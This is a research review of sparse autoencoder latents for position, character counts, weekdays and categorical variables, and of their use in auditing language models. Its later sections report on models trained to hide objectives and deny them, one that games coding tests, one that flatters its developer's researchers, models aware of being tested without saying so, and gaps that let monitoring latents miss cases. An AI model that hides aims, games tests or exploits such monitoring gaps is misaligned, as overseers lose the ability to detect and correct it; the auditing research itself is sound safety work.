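Position is easy to study in GPT-2 small because the model adds a learned position vector to each token's own vector before the first layer. In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) examined an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on these sums for texts of up to 128 tokens. They could test it on every combination of token and position. They averaged each latent's activation over all tokens at each position and used the highest average as its position score. Only about 50 latents had high scores, and almost none responded to both token and position.

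Most position latents cover a range of positions. If positions were unordered values, the theory would predict 128 latents, one for each position, since each position holds on less than 1% of inputs and none is common enough to become a default. Before the ReLU, a latent's strength oscillates along the text, and only one peak is above zero. The first few positions, however, each have one or more latents of their own. Their vectors are further apart than those of later positions, so they behave more like separate values. Chughtai and Lau suggest that later positions share latents because their neighbouring vectors are so similar.

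The latents' behavior up to position 128 also didn't predict their behavior beyond it. GPT-2 accepts longer texts, but the SAE's training data didn't include the later position vectors. At those positions, the SAE's position latents fired as if the tokens came much earlier in the text, and the reconstruction error rose sharply. Latents for words misfired too, including one for arrows such as "->" that fired on "leep". SAEs for the Pythia models, which encode position differently, don't seem to have this problem.

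### Latents that measure distance in Gemma 2

Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B track distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. They projected activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each onto each dense latent's decoder direction, then computed the rank correlation between this projection and the distance from the start of the text, the last newline or the last full stop. Rank correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. They counted a latent as tracking position if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

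Sentence and paragraph latents occurred mainly before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole text occurred throughout the model. The paragraph latents were unaffected by newlines that the researchers inserted only as formatting, so these latents seem to follow real paragraph breaks.

This search can only find latents that rise or fall fairly steadily with position. A latent that peaks in the middle of a text and declines equally on both sides has zero rank correlation with position, so the search would miss latents like most of those in GPT-2. It also excludes narrow latents, because it only considers those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. The result is good evidence that Gemma has directions that roughly measure distance, but the rest of its position code could still be a curve.

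### Counting characters in a line

To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to track how many characters the current line already has. The tokens don't carry this count, so the model has to compute it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they rewrapped to widths of 15 to 150 characters. Their dictionary was a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once.

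Ten latents tracked the character count within a line. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters, another between 45 and 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. At most counts, two latents were active. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Reconstructions from the ten latents followed this curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

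A curve in six dimensions keeps the 150 counts apart at similar activation lengths. On a straight line, the counts would either crowd together or require very large activations at the far end, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, but that doesn't show that the model stores it along a straight line.

Packing the curve into so few dimensions causes *ringing*, in which the cosine between the vectors for two counts is high when the counts are neighbours, negative when they are further apart, and positive again at still greater distances. All counts exclude each other equally, so a negative cosine between two count latents reflects this packing and doesn't mean their values are opposites.

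The model uses the curve. When the researchers removed the six dimensions that contain it, the model's predictions got worse mainly where the next token was a newline. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count. Making this swap only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

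The list of latents doesn't show how the model compares the count with the line width, which has its own curve. An attention head uses a linear map to rotate one curve relative to the other, so each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Without this map, the cosine between count and width vectors is never much above 0.25, but with it the best-matched vectors have a cosine close to 1. The head therefore responds when a line is nearly full, whatever its width. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

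The same computation can be written as a list of interactions between count latents and width latents. Gurnee and colleagues say that such a description can be true but needlessly complicated, and call the extra work of understanding it a "complexity tax". They also say the latents made the discovery possible. Their first attempts used only probes and failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

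Even so, the latents at first looked like dozens of vague newline detectors, and only tests on the rewrapped text revealed what they measured. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication on open models, also found position latents with hill-shaped responses and reported that automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

A dictionary with 150 latents, one per count, would also be a poor description here because it would suggest more precision than the activations contain. Probes trained to read the exact count after layer 1 had a typical error of 5 characters, so at that stage the model doesn't cleanly separate 42 from 43.

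### Weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by applying their cosine-based grouping to the latents of an ordinary SAE for GPT-2, which produced 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they reconstructed activations from its latents alone and plotted the results along pairs of principal components. Three clusters formed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined score for how hard a cluster is to split into simpler features. The first principal component of such clusters usually measured how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

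To find out whether models use these circles, the researchers gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

| Model | Weekday questions correct, of 49 | Month questions correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would give about 7 correct answers for days and 12 for months, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't use them for this task.

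For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the activations at the day's name form a circle. They moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the part of it outside the plane with that part's average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt that named the other day.

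They repeated the experiment on Mistral with the plane of the SAE's weekday cluster at layer 8. They measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so negative values mean that the intervention worked. The SAE's plane reached −2.01 and the fitted plane −2.58. At layer 6, the same SAE plane still reached −2.32, while the same fitted plane had almost no effect. The SAE's plane therefore transfers better between layers, although no single latent represents it.

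These interventions show that the plane contains enough information to choose the answer. But seven latents in that plane, one per day, would allow the same changes, so the interventions don't show whether the days are separate values or points on a curve. Two other experiments favour a curve. When the researchers moved the activation to arbitrary points in the plane, the answer depended on the angle. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, and phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. Without such phrases, the days sat at seven separate points with nothing between them. Weekdays are therefore both a set of values and an ordered circle.

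### What a larger dictionary does with a curve

A feature that is only on or off needs one latent, so a larger dictionary can use its extra latents for rarer features. When a feature lies on a curve, extra latents can keep reducing the loss a little. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask whether common curves could take up latents that rare features need. When they trained SAEs on a plain circle, the loss kept falling until dozens of latents tiled the circle.

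In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and n latents reduce the loss on a feature in proportion to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, even though only the most common feature was a curve.

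It is unclear whether real SAEs are in this situation. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. Their estimates of α are speculative. They infer a value of 0.5 to 0.7 from the firing rates of latents in Gemma Scope, but the slopes they measured (−0.57 to −0.74) should equal −(1+α), which would make α negative. Scaling laws for language models suggest an α of 0.07 to 0.34.

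The best evidence that curves may do little harm comes from synthetic features that vary in strength. The loss on these features stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The encoder may explain this, because a ReLU latent fires on everything beyond a flat boundary. That boundary can separate a narrow arc from the rest of a circle of fixed radius, but if the radius varies, it excludes weak inputs near the latent's direction and admits strong ones from much further around. The weekday cone that Engels and colleagues found does vary in strength.

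Michaud and colleagues also looked for very fine tiling in Gemma Scope, which would give neighbouring latents almost identical directions. Few latents had such a neighbour. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one SAE they inspected, those neighbours never fired. For character counts, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of three sizes tiled the curve in much the same way. They saw some splitting, but the split latents depended on line width as well as the count. Three latents covered roughly the same range of counts, but one fired more on long lines and another fired mainly near the end of a line.

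### Captured, shattered and diluted curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve:

| Arrangement | Which latents fire along the curve | Couplings between latents |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group everywhere | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Different latents in different regions, rarely together | Strongly negative |
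| Dilution | Many redundant latents with partly overlapping ranges | Mixed |

The couplings come from a model of which latents are on (s = 1) and off (s = −1):

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j fire together more often than expected from their individual firing rates and the other latents, and negative if they fire together less often than expected.

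The researchers trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on weekdays, years, colours, temperatures and other ordered or continuous variables. For each variable, they added latents one at a time, choosing the one that most improved the reconstruction. Accuracy levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the variable occupies, which indicates dilution. Some extra latents are unavoidable, because latents that can't be negative need at least three directions to surround a circle in a two-dimensional plane.

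Individual latents still had recognisable ranges. Different latents dominated for different days of the week. For years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Ten digit latents and ten decade latents can identify any year in a century, so the SAEs had partly turned one ordered variable into two categorical ones. The model's geometry may encourage this, since Bhalla and colleagues describe its representation of years as a helix, which can bring years with the same last digit close together.

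They also compared ways of grouping latents that belong to the same variable, using nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and the rates at which latents fired together recovered the groups best, while the cosine similarity of decoder directions failed. The test was small, and clustering by cosine similarity did find the weekdays in GPT-2, but the failure is a reason not to rely on directions alone. In a search without labels, they also used the couplings to find a group of latents for political bias, a variable close to stance.

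### A test for order

Comparing the directions and firing patterns of latents can help distinguish unordered categories from ordered values. An analyst would first use couplings to find a group of latents, including strongly negative couplings because both exclusive values and a shattered curve produce them.

The next step is to subtract the group's average direction from each direction and compare the cosines between the remainders. Seven unordered values at the corners of a regular simplex have a cosine of −0.17 for every pair. Seven values evenly spaced on a circle have cosines of 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90 at one, two and three steps apart. Both average −0.17, so only the pattern distinguishes them. The analyst can also check whether the expected order fits the cosines better than the alternatives. Seven days can form a ring in 360 different orders, so if the cosines had nothing to do with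 the calendar, the calendar order would fit best only once in 360 times.

Firing patterns provide a second comparison:

| | Unordered category | Ordered values on a tiled curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines between latents | Similar for all pairs | Depend on distance in the order, possibly with ringing |
| Latents that fire together | None, or any values between which the model is undecided | Mainly neighbours |

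Each comparison can mislead on its own. The latents of a shattered curve rarely fire together, so the curve looks like a category if we consider only which latents fire. Unequal cosines can also come from a hierarchy, in which "dog" and "cat" are closer to each other than to "trout" without any order among the three. Inputs between two values can help, as "very late on Monday" did, but they aren't always conclusive. A model might represent uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday as the average of their two points, which lies at 90% of the circle's radius, close to where an actual in-between value would be.

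The character count passes both parts of the test, since neighbouring latents have similar directions and fire together. Positions in GPT-2 also look ordered, except for the first few, which have latents of their own. Weekdays have the cosine similarities of an ordered variable, but they are seven separate points, so it is possible for each latent to fire on only one day. An analyst who looked only at firing could mistake weekdays for an unordered category.

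## Does the distortion matter for auditing?

Mistaking weekdays for an unordered category would do little harm. Similar mistakes could matter more in an audit, where researchers examine a model's internals for hidden aims, deception or awareness of being tested because the model may not reveal these in what it writes. In its system card (safety report) for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that the model shows significant rates of awareness of being tested and doesn't always mention it.

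Many of the properties auditors care about are categorical, at least roughly. A model may treat a conversation as a test, as real use or as neither in particular, and it may favour one country's interests over those of the others. An auditor can use a dictionary to discover properties that nobody thought to look for, to monitor a known property, to conclude that a property is absent, or to intervene on the model. The same fault in the dictionary has different consequences for each use:

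| Use | The value has no latent | Several latents share the value | Other latents absorb some cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | No direct lead, though latents for other values may point to the variable | More latents to read, but more chances to notice one | Little harm, since a few firings are enough for a lead |
| Monitoring | No alarm | An alarm on one latent misses most cases, but an alarm on all of them works | The alarm misses the same kinds of case every time |
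| Concluding absence | Silence means nothing | The silence of one latent means little | Silence misleads in the absorbed contexts |
| Intervention | No latent to turn up or down | Changing one latent has a partial effect | Turning off the general latent changes nothing in the absorbed cases |

### How much silence proves

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 2% chance that a model treats a certain prompt as a test. The dictionary has a latent for "this is a test" with perfect precision, and on this prompt the latent is silent. If p is the prior probability and r is the latent's recall, the probability that the model nevertheless treats the prompt as a test is

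p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

If a latent has a recall of 0.95 and doesn't fire, the probability falls from 2% to 0.1%. With a recall of 0.35, which is one reading of the Othello coverage scores, it falls only to 1.3%. If the latent did fire, that would settle the question at either recall. A latent with low recall can therefore be very useful for discovery even though it is nearly useless for ruling something out.

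Checking more tokens helps much less when a latent's gaps are systematic, and absorption and splitting produce gaps that cover whole kinds of text. If each of ten tokens had an independent 35% chance of activating the latent, and it fired on none of them, the probability would fall to about 0.03%. But suppose the latent always fires when a test looks like an exam, which covers 35% of cases, and never when it looks like a coding task. An auditor who doesn't know where the gap lies can't lower the probability below 1.3% by checking more tokens of the same kind. If all the tokens come from coding tasks, the latent's failure to fire provides no evidence.

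*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a gap of this sort in Gemma 2 9B. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. Testing it on more French text would therefore not have made its inactivity better evidence that the phrase was absent.

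An auditor can't find such gaps by reading the examples on which a latent fires. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) makes this point about a latent for harmful requests, whose firings can't show which harmful requests it misses. The paper proposes measuring *sensitivity*, the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to its known examples. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses paraphrases for the same purpose, but cautions that some rare latents may respond to a particular wording by design, so failing to fire on a paraphrase isn't always a fault.

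The dictionary may also have no latent for the property. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that on synthetic data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. If a dictionary had an 8% chance of containing the relevant latent, failing to find it would lower the probability only from 2% to 1.8%. Dictionaries for real models may do better, but auditors have no list of true features to check them against.

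Losing the latent for a default value may not matter much for auditing. If a model is honest on most inputs, the theory predicts that "honest" moves into the bias and "deceptive" keeps its latent, which is the one an auditor wants. An SAE trained mainly on transcripts of safety tests could be an exception, because "this is a test" might be the most common value. The greater danger for rare values is that the dictionary never learns them.

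### Monitoring known properties

When researchers can label examples of a property, they can train a linear probe to detect it instead of relying on a latent. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They also trained five kinds of classifier on the original activations. They then tested whether adding the SAE classifiers to those five methods improved results when validation data determined which method to use for each task. SAE classifiers were chosen on 14 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

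The SAE classifiers also gave no consistent advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. These classifiers used only the last token of each prompt. In a sample of 60 tasks, SAE classifiers that used the whole prompt did better than ordinary classifiers on 19.6% of tasks, but this fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers also used the whole prompt.

Several of the tasks concern one value of a categorical variable, such as whether a place is in Manhattan or whether an athlete plays basketball. The overall result combines these tasks with the rest, so it doesn't show whether categories are especially difficult. Splitting should do limited harm in this test anyway, because a classifier with 16 latents can combine the latents that a value is split across. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found that newer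 designs did only slightly better, by a statistically insignificant margin. If absorption were the main obstacle, Matryoshka SAEs should have stood out, because they greatly reduce it.

In a more safety-related comparison, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, even when a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) disguised it. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with new jailbreaks. A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training distribution and above 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single latent did worse than the linear probe. Classifiers with five or more latents were nearly perfect on the training distribution but lost more accuracy on the new prompts than the linear probe did, which was the opposite of what the team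 had expected.

Part of the loss came from reconstruction. A probe trained on the SAE's output instead of the original activations lost 0.048 on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced this loss to 0.039 and improved the best single latent, but a gap remained. These and other negative results led the team to deprioritize SAE research.

The team suggests that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the SAE may be working properly while the probe mixes many concepts. Alternatively, the concept may exist and the SAE may fail to learn it. Marks, an Anthropic researcher who commented on the results, argues that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe here. In this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, not whether the latents are accurate.

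An auditor with good labels should therefore start with a probe, but latents can still help check the labeled data. When the DeepMind team inspected the latents that best separated its harmful and harmless prompts, one responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. The team fixed this before comparing the methods, and the fix helped the linear probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar flaws in datasets, but they could also find them with ordinary classifiers.

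An auditor who has too few labels to train a probe can still monitor a group of latents. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main latent for a concept fires in seven of ten cases and other latents cover the remaining three. An alarm on the main latent has a recall of 70%, while an alarm on the whole group would catch all ten cases. The other latents are hard to find because they may look like detectors for something else, as the latent for "short" did.

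### Discovering hidden behaviour

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the negative results mostly concern tasks in which researchers name a concept in advance and then detect it or steer towards it. Many methods can do that, but SAEs have an advantage when researchers don't yet know which concepts they are looking for, such as which properties of a headline predict clicks, because an SAE supplies a list of candidates. Splitting does little damage to such a list. If a dictionary has five narrow latents for deception instead of one broad latent, the auditor only has to notice one of them.

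Auditing games directly test whether auditors can discover a hidden aim that researchers have trained into a model. In the game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams found the aim. Marks, who led that work, writes that SAE-based methods at first seemed to be the best approach, but that searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative. Success in the game therefore shows that SAEs can help an audit, but not that they were necessary.

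In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such games repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The agent questioned each model, used one additional tool and submitted ten guesses. It did this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied text openings for the target to continue. The SAE tool gave little benefit overall. It listed the 50 strongest latents at each token of 50 general prompts, after a filter removed tokens whose latents had no common theme.

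The SAE did help with one behaviour, scepticism towards laws that regulate AI. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it. The latents pointed to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the model's answers showed its bias. The agent therefore got mainly the topic from the dictionary and found the stance through conversation. An audit can work this way even if stance latents are tied to topics or one side of an issue has no latent. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

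It isn't clear that the dictionary caused the failures either. One model wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE's list included latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't form the right hypothesis. Another model praised only Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools that read activations helped. The general prompts may never have triggered that behaviour, in which case even a perfect dictionary could not have revealed it.

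Newer methods translate activations into sentences instead of lists of latents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two models, one that writes a description of an activation and one that reconstructs the activation from that description. In an auditing game based on the one from 2025, an auditor with this tool found the hidden aim in 12–15% of attempts. Without it, the auditor succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Earlier successes in this game had relied on tracing the odd behaviour back to the training data, which the auditor couldn't see this time.

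A written description can name a value directly and doesn't depend on a fixed list of latents, but it can be false. The tool's descriptions sometimes included details that weren't in the text, such as a phrase about a white jacket. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, which takes too much compute to do for every token of a long transcript. An SAE needs far less, so the two methods suit different parts of an audit.

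Anthropic used SAEs alongside the newer natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. The Opus 4.6 system card lists SAE features among the practical tools in the alignment assessment, together with attribution graphs (maps of how features influence each other) and activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations). For Mythos Preview, the SAE's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that model's system card.

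None of these studies isolates categorical structure as the cause of a failed audit. Researchers could test whether it causes failures by giving otherwise identical models a secret loyalty to one of several countries, then auditing them with dictionaries that represent the countries in different ways. If audits succeeded more often when the favoured country had its own latent, that would show that the distortion hinders auditing.

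### Changing one value into another

An auditor may want to know how a model would behave if it believed it was in real use. This means changing a category, so the intervention has to remove one value and add another. The Othello triangle shows why. If its centre is at zero, the vectors for "empty", "mine" and "yours" add up to zero. Adding "yours" to a square that is already "mine" gives

mine + yours = −empty

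This point lies outside the triangle and does not correspond to any state of the square. Removing "mine" without adding anything leaves the activation at the centre, which does not represent any one state more than the others. The correct change is to add "yours" and subtract "mine".

By the same reasoning, turning off a latent for "this is a test" could leave the variable unset instead of setting it to "real use". If "real use" is the default value, turning off the latent is enough to set it. An auditor therefore has to know which code the dictionary uses. Absorption could also make the intervention fail on some inputs, just as the first-letter swaps had no effect on some words.

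The large steering comparisons don't test replacing one value with another. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe one in which researchers tried to make a model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while still answering the user's question. Prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than increasing the activation of an SAE latent. But that task only requires adding a concept, not removing a competing value.

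Marks describes a case where intervening through latents has a clearer purpose. A classifier of biographies had learned to rely on gender, and the researchers had no labelled data that separated gender from what the classifier was meant to predict. They could still identify the latents related to gender and remove them. A simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later worked well too, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed. To remove a variable through its latents, researchers have to find the latents for all its values. If they remove only the latents for women, the classifier can still use those for men.

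Even a change with the right form can mislead an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues took the difference between activations for honest and dishonest answers and added it to the activations of the models they were auditing, which adds one value and subtracts the other. The auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

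### When the audited text differs from the training text

Audits often use long chats, code and agent transcripts, while many SAEs are trained on ordinary web text. Dorrell's convex hull condition can be used to check for a mismatch without labels, because a dictionary at an optimum for the audited text should satisfy it.

The GPT-2 SAE had no violations among 14 million pairs on text like its training data, and Dorrell found none on English Wikipedia either. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code. There were also more violations when Dorrell applied the SAE to other layers of the model, and the number increased with distance from the layer used in training.

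One of the latents involved responds to French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia it fired widely, including every time a grammatical latent for words like "as" did. The label "French loan word", though reasonable for the original text, was wrong there. An auditor could make the same mistake by labelling a latent "deception" after seeing it fire only in novels and news stories, then applying that label to records of a coding agent.

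Finding no violations is weaker evidence than finding one, because the pairwise test is lenient and covers only latents that fire often enough to measure. A latent that stops firing on the new text, as the "living room" latent did on French, drops out of the test, so the auditor also has to measure recall on that text.

### Different runs, different latents

Two SAEs can learn different latents from the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other and counted the two as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, and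 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each. When nine SAEs were trained for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings, so one training run can miss features that another finds. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason the runs differ. Absorption should decrease when more latents can be active at once, but the SAEs overlapped less in that case. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which fits the earlier observation that the penalty breaks ties between codes that reconstruct equally well.

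Training runs can disagree most about the latents that seem most important. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large activation values, which put most of the variance along one direction. Each TopK SAE rebuilds that direction from a different set of latents, whose other components cancel out. When one of these latents is removed, the remaining components no longer cancel and the model's predictions get worse, so the latent seems important.

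Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then had a match. The share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so much of the disagreement has other causes. They also cite a 2026 study that found that the subspaces spanned by latents largely recur across runs even when the latents don't. We would expect this if a variable has a stable block of directions that each SAE divides up differently.

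An SAE can contain the same information as another even when their individual latents don't match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares whole dictionaries by how the activity of each latent in one corresponds to activity in the other. If one SAE has a single latent and the other divides its cases equally among four, the firing similarity of each pair is √(1/4), or 0.5, so all four pairs would fail a cutoff of 0.7. The paper's method assigns a quarter of the first latent's activity to each of the four, which reveals the split.

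Additional runs can strengthen the conclusion that something is absent if their gaps fall in different places. Suppose two latents from separate runs each have a recall of 0.35 and their gaps are independent. If neither fires, the earlier 2% falls to about 0.9%. If both have the same gap because the same common words cause absorption in each run, the second latent adds no evidence.

### Practical checks

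These results suggest several checks before an auditor relies on a dictionary:

1. **Start from the property and search for latents.** *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores each latent by its precision and recall on the known feature it matches best, then averages over latents. A feature with no latent can't lower that average. An auditor should instead list every value of the variable, including the harmless ones, and find the latents that best detect each value.
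2. **Measure recall on cases like those in the audit.** These should include paraphrases, other languages and other formats. If a latent fires on all of 59 independent cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that its recall on such cases is at least 0.95. Fifty-nine tokens from one conversation don't count as 59 cases.
3. **Compare the latents with a linear probe.** Cases that the probe catches and the latents miss can reveal gaps, and active latents on those cases may belong in the monitored group.
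4. **Test the dictionary on the audit transcripts.** Violations of Dorrell's condition and large changes in firing rates are reasons to relabel latents or train the SAE further on similar text. A high reconstruction score isn't enough. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.
5. **Repeat the search with another training run.** If a latent has no match, the auditor should look for a group of latents that covers the same cases before treating it as an accident of training.
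6. **Check that an intervention changed the value.** After removing one value and adding another, the auditor can use a separate probe to see whether the new value is present, and test whether the model's behaviour changes across several kinds of prompt.
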